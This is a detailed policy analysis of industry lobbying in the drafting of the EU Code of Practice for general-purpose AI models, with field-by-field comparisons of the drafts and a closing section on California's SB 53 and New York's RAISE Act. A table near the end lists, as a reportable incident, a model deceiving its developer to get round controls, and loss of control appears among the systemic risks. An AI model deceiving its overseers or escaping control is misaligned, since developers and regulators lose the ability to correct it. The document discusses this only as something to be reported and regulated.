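In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the process. It draws on interviews with participants and on confidential lobbying papers. The table combines its findings with the Commission's description and a later complaint from members of the European Parliament.

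| | Developers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Directly to the chairs in their own workshops, and in the plenary | In working groups and plenaries, under tight restrictions |
| Written comments | On each draft | On each draft |
| Minutes of the developer workshops | Developers were in the room | The AI Office promised minutes but did not send them, participants said |
| Separate workshops | Four rounds, starting in October 2024 | One for civil society, after the third draft |
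| Text after March 2025 | Most developers reportedly saw the full final draft | No further public draft before the final text |

Participants couldn't unmute themselves or type in a chat. They submitted questions in advance on an online platform and voted for the ones they wanted answered, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. This kind of vote favours broad questions that many people share, so a specialist's question about how developers should count failed training runs would probably have lost to a general question about copyright.

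Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document being discussed. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. In Sutton's model, users of a template can afford to lobby only if they share the cost, and sharing it was harder without a list of participants.

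Written comments gave the other participants a fairer chance. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) cites the Act's recitals and an engineering consortium's list of hazards to argue that developers can't leave systemic risks to the companies that build on their models. But participants can't answer follow-up questions in a letter. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said officials told participants there that only minor changes were still possible.

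### Was this favouritism?

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anybody had received "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). His second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which confirms that developers had dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary.

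The Commission justifies the workshops by saying that the Code applies mainly to developers. That is a fair reason to consult them closely, since they know which requests they can meet. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding the minutes. More than 30 companies were invited to the workshops, including direct competitors such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies are unlikely to reveal trade secrets in front of so many rivals, so the AI Office could probably have published a summary with few deletions.

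Google complained of the opposite bias, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers, since developers with workshop invitations made up roughly 8% of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office approved. But under the rules for working groups, the other organisations shared ten questions per meeting, while developers could talk to the people writing the text.

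The separate workshops described in the investigation are beyond dispute, but its findings that minutes were missing and controversial questions were avoided rest on interviews, often anonymous, with participants who had reason to be unhappy. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) repeats the criticism, but the council was one of the investigation's sources, so this adds little independent support. The Commission holds workshop minutes and hundreds of feedback forms, which researchers can request under the EU's access-to-documents law, although a broad request can take months.

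### The consultants

In July 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that the AI Office had also hired external consultants to manage the drafting process. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

All three had ties to developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory:

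- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot AI assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, during the drafting.
- Intellera had belonged since April 2024 to the Accenture group, which called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- CEPS counted Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

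Earlier reporting said that Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients. That could be literally true, because a firm that helps customers install Microsoft's product is Microsoft's partner but not necessarily its supplier. Such a firm still earns more when the product sells well.

Insiders said the consultants organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. They did not write the Code itself. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks, because a chair with little time might never open the original comments. Suppose 40 organisations ask for a field on abandoned safety tests, each with a different reason. A summary could report 40 detailed requests or only "some support for more detail on testing". There is no public evidence that the consultants slanted a summary, and Wavestone would not say which tasks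 the three firms had performed.

On 4 June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, arguing that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). The Commission's tender had barred firms with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance", which leaves room for judgment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that ties to technology companies are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem even when legal.

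Precedents supported the complainants. In 2020 the European Ombudsman warned the Commission about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. In a later case, the Commission ended a consultancy contract after an inquiry opened, and the Ombudsman saw no need to investigate further. The Commission had meanwhile tightened its procurement guidance on "professional conflicting interests". But in June 2025 the Code was about five weeks from publication, so ending the disputed contract would have achieved little.

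The complaint appears to have had no published outcome. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three open inquiries on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none concerned the consultants. The lack of an inquiry does not clear them, because most complaints never lead to one. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* recorded 3,490 new complaints and 492 inquiries opened.

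One of the three inquiries concerned possible gaps between the Code and the Act, including on energy reporting. Anjinho closed an inquiry on general-purpose models and energy in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

### Behind closed doors, April to July 2025

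Participants sent their last comments at the end of March, and the chairs then finished the text in private, missing the Act's deadline of 2 May. During this period, anyone who could reach the Commission in other ways had an advantage over the remaining participants, who had no draft to respond to.

In late April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter that called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving it. The threat behind the letter was already public, since a US executive order in February had raised the possibility of tariffs against governments that tax or fine American technology companies.

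The letter's largest demand failed, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Its influence on the Code is harder to judge because the Commission had already moved in the same direction before the letter arrived. In February, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft, published a month later, was weaker in several places.

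Some companies reportedly had a further chance to influence the text. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Members of the European Parliament objected that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, but nobody had consulted Parliament about it. Parliament had invited the chairs to a meeting in December 2024, when only the second draft was due.

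These accounts disagree about how many companies were involved, and both are second-hand. Gardhouse and colleagues later wrote that industry had shaped the Code "to a significant extent", but Oueslati also co-wrote that paper, and it cites the earlier article. Regnier's denial in April doesn't settle the matter either, because he spoke before most of this access would have taken place. Early access to a nearly finished text could be harmless if developers only checked it for technical mistakes, but it matters more if they could say which clauses would stop them from signing.

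### The value of a signature

The Commission wanted developers to sign because a code that few of them followed would be of little use. One civil society participant told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the developers, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had also expressed doubt.

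Other participants could not make a comparable threat. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, which embarrassed the Commission but did not lose the Code any signatures. Some civil society groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them.

An invented example shows when a threat to refuse to sign a code should work. Of ten developers, five would sign a strict draft with 20 reporting fields, while nine would sign a softer draft with 15.

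| | Strict draft | Softer draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fields completed by signatories | 5 × 20 = 100 | 9 × 15 = 135 |
| Total if non-signers report nothing | 100 | 135 |
| Total if the law obtains 10 fields from each non-signer | 150 | 145 |

If developers that refuse to sign can avoid reporting, the drafters get more information by accepting the softer draft. If the law still requires those developers to complete ten fields each, the strict draft yields slightly more information, and the threat not to sign no longer gives the drafters a reason to concede. These totals count all fields equally, so they overstate the value of the softer draft if the five fields it omits matter most for safety.

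In the summer of 2025, the law was a weak safeguard against developers refusing to sign the Code. Non-signers must still obey the law, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* confirms, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules for another year, and models already on the market had a two-year grace period, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Making the Code generally valid would have reduced the benefit of refusing, but the Commission never used its former power to do so.

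The Commission also offered incentives. Andrews reported that signatories would get a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. When the Code came out, Virkkunen said that "AI stakeholders" had helped to design it and that it was "aligned with their needs", and invited all developers to sign. The term "stakeholders" can include civil society, but only developers could sign. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the AI, Data & Analytics Network, quotes Virkkunen's statement in full.

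### Who signed

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* records. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Model Documentation Form is in the transparency chapter, so xAI did not commit under the Code to completing it, though it still had to meet the Act's documentation duties in some other way.

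Google's decision is the best evidence that concessions helped to win signatures. When Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, it said the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. It still criticised the Code's effect on European competitiveness. The statement doesn't prove that Google would have refused the earlier version, because a company that signs a text it has attacked for months has reason to say the text has improved.

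The third draft softened several measures that technology companies disliked, but Meta still refused to sign. This is evidence against the view that the drafters simply traded weaker rules for signatures. They could not take the changes back, so the companies that signed, including Meta's competitors, benefited from changes that Meta had helped demand.

CCIA Europe, an industry association whose members include Google and Meta, said the final text was still too prescriptive. This shows that companies did not get everything they wanted. But it is weak evidence of how much they did get, because an association has reason to keep complaining while the AI Office decides how to apply the Code and standards bodies prepare to replace it.

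The AI Office can no longer hope to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from them and fine them. If it uses those powers on non-signers, companies will gain less leverage by threatening not to sign when the Code is revised than they did in 2025.

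## Comparing the drafts of the EU forms field by field

Developers had much better access to the Code's drafters than other participants did. A researcher can find out whether that access changed what developers must write down by comparing the three drafts (November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025) with the final Code of July 2025.

### The final Model Documentation Form

Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the drafting on transparency. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter*, divide the July form into eight groups:

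| Group | What the developer writes | Do downstream providers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of the developer, the model and any underlying models; release dates; proof that a copy is genuine | Mostly |
| Model properties | Architecture, design choices, types of input and output, number of parameters | Mostly, with a range for the parameters |
| Distribution and licences | How customers get the model, and on what terms | Mostly |
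| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable products | Yes |
| Training process | Main stages and the reasons for key choices | No |
| Data | Types, sources, amount, collection and filtering | Types, sources and processing only |
| Training compute | Duration, number of operations, method of counting | No |
| Energy | Electricity used in training, computation needed for a sample task | No |

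Developers should give downstream providers the information meant for them without being asked, but officials have to request theirs. Many of the answers are short, with suggested lengths ranging from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process. The suggested lengths total about 3,000 words, compared with about 2,900 in March, so the form did not get shorter overall, but what developers have to cover changed.

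### From the December table to the March form

In December the drafters had only a table of items to document. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, wanted developers to record several things that the March form left out:

- all tests of the model and their results;
- the share of training data that came from each kind of source;
- which organisations managed the people who created or labelled data, where those people worked and how many there were;
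- the emissions from training, and the location and energy supply of the chips.

The loss of the test results matters most. Developers of models with systemic risk still had to document their evaluations, but the developer of a smaller model could now complete the form without giving any results. The law only partly explains this. The Act's annex does not list test results among the minimum contents, but Article 53 itself requires developers to document the testing process and the results of evaluation, and the form has no field for this.

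Some of the changes match requests in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register. The table compares eight of the paper's requests with the final Code. Inference is the computation a model does when it answers. The safety framework is the developer's general plan for managing systemic risk.

| Request | Result in July 2025 |
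|---|---|
| Drop the account of how the architecture departs from standard practice | Gone from the form, but developers of models with systemic risk keep a detailed description of the architecture |
| Drop details of each training step | A general description of the main steps |
| Drop the lists of permitted high-risk systems and restricted tasks | Developers may describe either suitable or unsuitable uses |
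| Drop detailed accounts of how developers dealt with risky training data | Six items became two |
| Drop the computation used for inference | Kept |
| Drop six-monthly checks of the safety framework | A check every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise |
| Drop a target for the share of engineering hours | No such target |
| Avoid "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators | Free access to the most capable version and to one with the fewest safeguards |

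The drafters fully met one of these requests and refused two. On the other five they settled for less detail or less frequent checks, the kind of compromise that Sutton's lobbying model would predict. But the December draft drew 336 submissions, so others may have made the same requests. The chairs also had their own reason to cut, since they say they concentrated on streamlining and simplifying the text (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The partial matches are therefore weak evidence that this paper changed anything.

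The items on risky data make a somewhat stronger case because the drafters cut them twice. The December form had separate fields for how developers dealt with child abuse material, copyrighted works, personal data, bias, other harmful data and other legal problems. The March form had three such fields, and the July form has two. Merging fields can be harmless, but the wording also became narrower, as the next comparison shows.

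### March and July side by side

Oliver and Bommasani, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, introduced the form itself. These are the main differences between that version and the final one:

| Field | March 2025 | July 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra items for systemic risk | Evaluation, adversarial testing, model adaptations, system architecture | Removed | The safety chapter recovers most of them |
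| Keeping old versions | Ten years from the model's withdrawal | Ten years from its release on the EU market | Developers can delete records sooner |
| Training compute, training time and amount of data | One version of each figure | Precise figures for the AI Office, coarser ones for national authorities | National officials can check less |
| Underlying models | Every model it builds on, with a copy of or link to the documentation if accessible | Names and versions of models the developer modified or fine-tuned | Readers must find the documentation themselves |
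| Unsuitable data | Separate fields on illegal or harmful content and on personal data | One field on unsuitable sources, with illegal content and unlawful use of personal data as examples | Less reason to mention legal but dangerous content |
| User data | Which products and services it came from | Not requested | Readers learn only that the developer used such data |
| Distribution | Every channel the developer knows of | Channels on the EU market | No picture of access elsewhere |
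| Training process | 200 suggested words, plus a field on the relevance of different parameters | 400 suggested words that also cover the parameters | A somewhat fuller account |
| Questions from downstream providers | An answer "in a timely manner" | An answer within 14 days, save for exceptional circumstances | A deadline they can enforce more easily |

A developer might remove detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus from its training data, even though publishing them was legal. Under the March wording, this clearly belonged in the field on harmful content. Under the July wording, the developer has to decide whether the source was "unsuitable" for the model's intended uses. It may well decide that it was, but if it leaves the answer blank, an official can't tell whether it did no filtering or read the question narrowly.

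The lobbying paper's objection to such fields was that the industry lacks standard methods for tracking this information, so readers might misinterpret it. That is a stronger reason to ask developers to explain their methods, as both forms do for training compute, than to ask about fewer kinds of data.

### Where the systemic-risk items went

The biggest visible cut was the block at the end of the March form for models with systemic risk. But Oliver and Bommasani state in the final transparency chapter that Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter covers this part of the Act's documentation duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, set out both that measure and the Model Report. Together they recover most of the block:

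| March item | Where it is in July | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation strategies and results | A detailed description under Measure 10.1; all relevant results in the Model Report | Yes |
| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Not named in Measure 10.1, but one of the listed methods of evaluation | Mostly |
| Model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning | Not named; covered in detail only where they are safety measures | Partly |
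| System architecture | A detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the developer knows | Mostly |

The real gap between the Code and the Act concerns model adaptations. Suppose a developer takes a finished model and trains it for another month to carry out long computer tasks without supervision. This training is not a safety measure, so Measure 10.1 does not call for a detailed account of it. The developer gives a high-level description of the training method in the Model Report and has the form's 400 words on training for any further detail. The Act's annex still requires a detailed description of adaptations, so a developer that wrote only what the Code lists could fall short of the law. The Code acknowledges that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

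Removing duplication is a convincing explanation for moving the block. Three of the four March items already excused developers from repeating what was in the Model Report, and no known company request matches the move. Removing duplication does not explain why adaptations dropped out of the list, but that omission may have been an oversight.

Under the December draft, national authorities as well as the AI Office could request this documentation, while Measure 10.1 mentions only the AI Office. But the move to the safety chapter brings in xAI, which signed only that chapter.

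### Shorter retention, rounder figures and missing documents

If a developer releases a model in August 2025 and withdraws it in August 2030, the March wording would require it to keep old versions of its documentation until 2040, while the July wording allows it to delete them in 2035. If the model stayed on sale for 11 years, the developer could delete the earliest records while customers were still using the model.

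Article 54 of the Act offers a good explanation for this change. Under it, developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who must keep the documentation for ten years from the model's release. The July wording gives everyone the same end date. The lobbying paper contains no request about retention, since the December draft set no period for these records. The change helps developers, but there is little reason to think lobbying caused it.

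The coarser figures for national authorities are harder to explain. A training run of 95 days and one of 175 days would both reach a national official as "3–6 months". The official also loses the number of days that the chips ran, which the AI Office can use to check the training compute. The form's own example is 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can do about 312 trillion operations a second. If the developer achieved 40% of that speed, the total would be:

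400,000 × 86,400 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An AI Office official who saw a reported total three times as large would know to ask why, but a national official who had only a range of months and an order of magnitude could not do this calculation.

In December the drafters had put the AI Office and the national authorities in the same column, with the same figures. One reason to separate them is that national authorities mostly check products built on a model, so they seldom need its exact size. Another is that a trade secret is more likely to leak when more offices hold it. The lobbying paper contains a general complaint about trade secrets but no request for a second, coarser set of figures, so the evidence that companies influenced this change is weak.

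The change to the field on underlying models affects companies that adapt other developers' models. Oliver and Bommasani's March example was llama-3.1-nemotron-70b, which builds on Llama 3.1. Its developer would have named Llama 3.1 and either attached or linked to its documentation or reported that the documentation was not accessible. Now the developer only has to name Llama 3.1. A downstream provider that wants to know how the underlying model behaves must ask a company it may have no contract with.

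The July field also covers only models already placed on the market. A developer that fine-tunes its own unreleased model can leave the field blank, but may have to mention the model elsewhere if the developer used it to generate training data.

The law could plausibly explain this change too. The Act limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification, and the company may have no right to pass on the original developer's documents. But the March text had already dealt with missing access by letting developers state that they lacked it. The drafters went further than that problem required when they dropped the link altogether, and no known request explains why.

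### Two gains for readers

The 14-day deadline places some burden on developers and mainly benefits their customers. A company building a medical product on a model can now plan around a date. Under the new text, developers owe this extra information only on request and only as far as it is relevant to the customer's product, and they can still protect trade secrets. The drafts don't show who asked for the deadline.

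The July field on training has twice the suggested length of the March version, but the gain is smaller than it looks because the field also absorbed a separate March question about parameters, which had no suggested length. Neither suggested length is binding. Even so, these changes are evidence against the view that the drafters gave developers whatever they wanted in the closed final months.

### The energy fields

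Most of the information on energy disappeared between December and March:

| Item | December 2024 | March and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in training | Yes | Yes |
| Owner and location of the hardware | Yes | No |
| Sources of the electricity | Yes | No |
| Emissions from training | Yes | No |
| Electricity used for inference | No | No |
| Computation for a sample inference task | Yes | Yes |

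A reader can't work out a training run's effect on the climate without knowing its energy sources. Two developers could both enter 10,000 megawatt-hours in the form for a training run. The run would cause about 8,000 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but only 200 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.02.

The Act mentions the model's energy consumption but not its emissions, so the drafters had a legal reason to remove emissions. That reason does not cover the energy used for inference. In a footnote to the July form, Oliver and Bommasani accept that the Act's reference to energy consumption includes it, but they ask only for computation because the energy also depends on things outside the model. The point is fair, since the same answer takes more electricity on an old chip than on a new one. But a developer that runs its own model could still measure the electricity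 the model uses.

The July version also explicitly lets developers write "N/A" for training energy if the company that supplies their chips or computing service withholds critical information. As in March, they must then state what kind of information they lack. The new text adds that developers can estimate energy from the computing resources they used, which should make "N/A" harder to justify.

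On the available evidence, company lobbying explains these fields poorly. The lobbying paper proposed removing the computation used for inference, but the drafters kept it. The European Ombudsman's October 2026 decision encouraged the Commission to do more on energy data, but the Ombudsman cannot order it to add a field. If the Commission uses its power to set a measurement method, that method will replace the form's own questions on the subject.

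### What the Model Report must contain

The Model Report is much more demanding than the form. Samwald and colleagues require developers of models with systemic risk to cover:

- **The model:** its architecture, abilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, how people use it, and how it should behave, including the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.
- **The decision to go ahead:** a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, the conditions under which the argument would fail, and any part that outsiders played in the decision.
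- **The risks:** how the developer identified and estimated them, and how they compare with and without safeguards.
- **The tests:** all results relevant to those risks, the methods and scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- **The safeguards:** every safety and security measure, and the limitations of the safety measures.
- **Outside reviews:** any available reports from independent evaluators, or the reason why there was no independent evaluation.
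- **What comes next:** plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discovery that changes the wider risk, such as a much more efficient way to train models.

Developers must create the report before they release the model and give the AI Office access to it by the time of release. They may black out parts of it only if national security law requires this. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but must first provide an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risk.

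A developer must update the report when it has reason to think that its safety argument no longer holds. It must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will soon replace it. Smaller companies may give less detail.

### The safety text across the drafts

| Subject | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
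| Performance indicators | Many, some with percentage targets | None |
| Independent evaluation before release | In specified cases | The normal rule, with two exemptions |
| Publication | Safety framework and Model Report, or a similar document | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Checks of the safety framework | Every six months; the AI Office receives the assessment of whether it is adequate | Every 12 months or sooner; no automatic copy for the AI Office |
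| Risks that every developer must assess | Five, including illegal discrimination | Four, without it |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay; keep records for at least 12 months | Report within two to 15 days; keep records for at least five years |

One of the December indicators measured the share of identified risks for which the Model Report compared the model with and without safeguards, with a target of 100%. The third draft dropped all the indicators, and Oliver, Peukert and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. That is true of this indicator, because the report must now include the comparison. But officials lost some numbers that would have made companies easier to compare, such as the share of its evaluations that each company repeated every six months.

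The lobbying paper had criticized one percentage target and proposed simpler indicators, but it had not proposed removing all of them. The drafters had already called the indicators preliminary in December, so simplification explains the change at least as well as lobbying does.

#### Outside evaluation

The first draft required developers to arrange independent expert testing before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. In December the drafters limited this requirement to developers that could not show that their model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or that lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves.

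In a note explaining the change, the drafters reported developers' objections that there were too few qualified evaluators, that the work could be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the rule might become a requirement for approval before release. Others had asked for stricter testing. The drafters recorded the companies' objections as a reason for the change, which is strong evidence that companies influenced the December text.

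The July text partly reversed that concession. Independent evaluation is now the default, and a developer that wants an exemption for a "similarly safe" model must meet a stricter test. The new model must score no higher than an earlier safe model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not create a materially different kind of danger. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model, so it can't easily use a rival's secret model for the comparison. The other exemption applies when a developer has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

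In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre policy brief, Torchio and Goodger (2025) suggest that outside evaluation may become normal because companies want new models to differ from old ones. Counting exemptions alone can therefore be misleading. The July text has more detailed exemptions than the November one, but it probably covers more models than the December one.

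#### Publication and timing

Companies' influence is easiest to see in the rules on who reads the safety reports and when. In December the drafters wrote that they had eased the publication rules after developers complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. They let developers remove sensitive commercial information and instead publish a system card, which many already released with a new model.

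In July the duty to publish became conditional. Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they need not publish one for a similarly safe model. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but only at a high level. The Act does not require developers to publish these reports, and some details could help attackers. These are good reasons to allow redactions, but weaker reasons to require publication only if the developer first finds it necessary. The final chapter contains no note on the change, so the evidence of influence is only suggestive for July, although it is strong for the December change.

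Developers also feared that sending the report early would amount to asking for permission. The drafters responded in December by clarifying that it was due at release, but still encouraged developers to share it two weeks earlier. The final text drops that encouragement and adds a possible delay of 15 business days. Torchio and Goodger warn that officials may discover a danger only when it is too late, and want interim reports before release.

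An earlier change may matter as much. Under the first draft, the Model Report had to match the document the company used internally to make its decision. Some respondents objected that this was burdensome and that company lawyers might require approval before staff could research a risk. The drafters removed the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead. The objection is plausible, since people write less frankly when they know a regulator will read their work. But a company can now prepare one document for its managers and another for the AI Office, and an official who sees only the second can't check whether the two agree.

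Incident reporting, by contrast, became stricter. The December draft required developers to report serious incidents without undue delay but set no fixed number of days. They now have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Respondents had asked for more clarity on how to report, so some companies may have welcomed the firm deadlines anyway.

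#### Illegal discrimination

Every version of the Code has listed systemic risks. Torchio and Goodger count six in the first draft. The December draft had five that every signatory had to assess, including large-scale illegal discrimination, such as using a model for automated decisions that unlawfully disadvantage many people. The policy brief describes discrimination as optional in that draft, but Oliver, Peukert and colleagues put it on the mandatory list.

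The final list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is now one of the examples developers must draw on when they look for further risks. A developer can therefore conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model and leave out any estimate of how likely or serious it would be. It still has to describe how it chose the risks.

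Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for discrimination to be removed from the mandatory list, according to the investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. This suggests that the two submissions had a common source, perhaps a trade association, so it is safer to count them as one coordinated request. Critics of the way the third draft ranked risks accused the drafters of putting corporate interests before human rights. Because the demand was contested, the companies' success is more informative than if nobody had objected.

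The law is again another possible explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate against job applicants. Separate rules in the Act cover high-risk uses such as hiring. But the definition was the same in December, when the drafters quoted it in full and still put discrimination on the list. Something other than the Act's wording must have changed their minds, perhaps legal advice or further discussion among themselves.

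This change is the clearest match between a request from named companies and the final text. It is still weaker evidence than the December note on publication, in which the drafters gave developers' complaints as their reason. The lobbying papers are confidential, so outsiders can't check their dates or see whether other participants had made the same request. The AI Office holds the survey responses and could settle both points by publishing them.

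## What US state laws require and what was cut from them

California's legislature leaves a fuller record of lobbying than the AI Office does, because its committees print letters for and against a bill with their analysis of it. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzes the state's bill on the most capable models as it stood on 16 July 2025. A second analysis with the same title, *SB 53* (2025), covers the early September version. Comparing the two shows what lawmakers cut in eight weeks and which cuts trade associations had requested.

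### What California and New York ask for

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and release reports.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
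| Published framework | How a large developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its models and handles incidents, among other subjects | Same |
| Release report | Basic facts such as intended uses; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
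| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Every two years |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Neither state tells developers how safe a model must be. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the California committee, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", then publishing and following them (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)). A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, which gives it a reason to keep the wording vague.

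California's law requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a confidential online portal. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of the risks from models they run internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, with the details combined and the names removed.

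New York's registration form covers the company rather than its models. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the developer's names, addresses, owners and three contacts. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5%, but a publicly traded one must name only holders of at least 50%, so most investors would no longer be named once a company went public. The state publishes the list of registered developers without their contacts and can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register.

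The law lets the office decide what else the form must contain. Large developers share the office's running costs, similar to the levy that funds the FASB. The office is still very new. In September, Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Registration opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

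### How SB 53 grew and shrank

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to get outside audits and be able to shut their models down, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which Senator Scott Wiener used as the basis for SB 53.

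In July 2025 the committee amended the new bill to add yearly independent audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million, and a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, a figure it took from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month.

The September version dropped the audits, cut the top fine to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Under the July text, developers would have published their assessments of the risks from internal use. Now they send the state a confidential summary. The definition of an incident also became much narrower:

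| Event | Reportable in July? | Reportable in the final law? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the values it learned in training) | Yes | Only if it causes death or injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or property loss | Only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test | Yes | Only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
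| A model first crosses a danger threshold | Yes | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Yes | Yes |

The July text would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final law, a developer does not have to report the theft until someone is injured, when it is too late for the state to prepare. The committee's July analysis had quoted the governor's experts on the value of learning about "near misses" in other industries, but this change removed such events from the reporting requirement.

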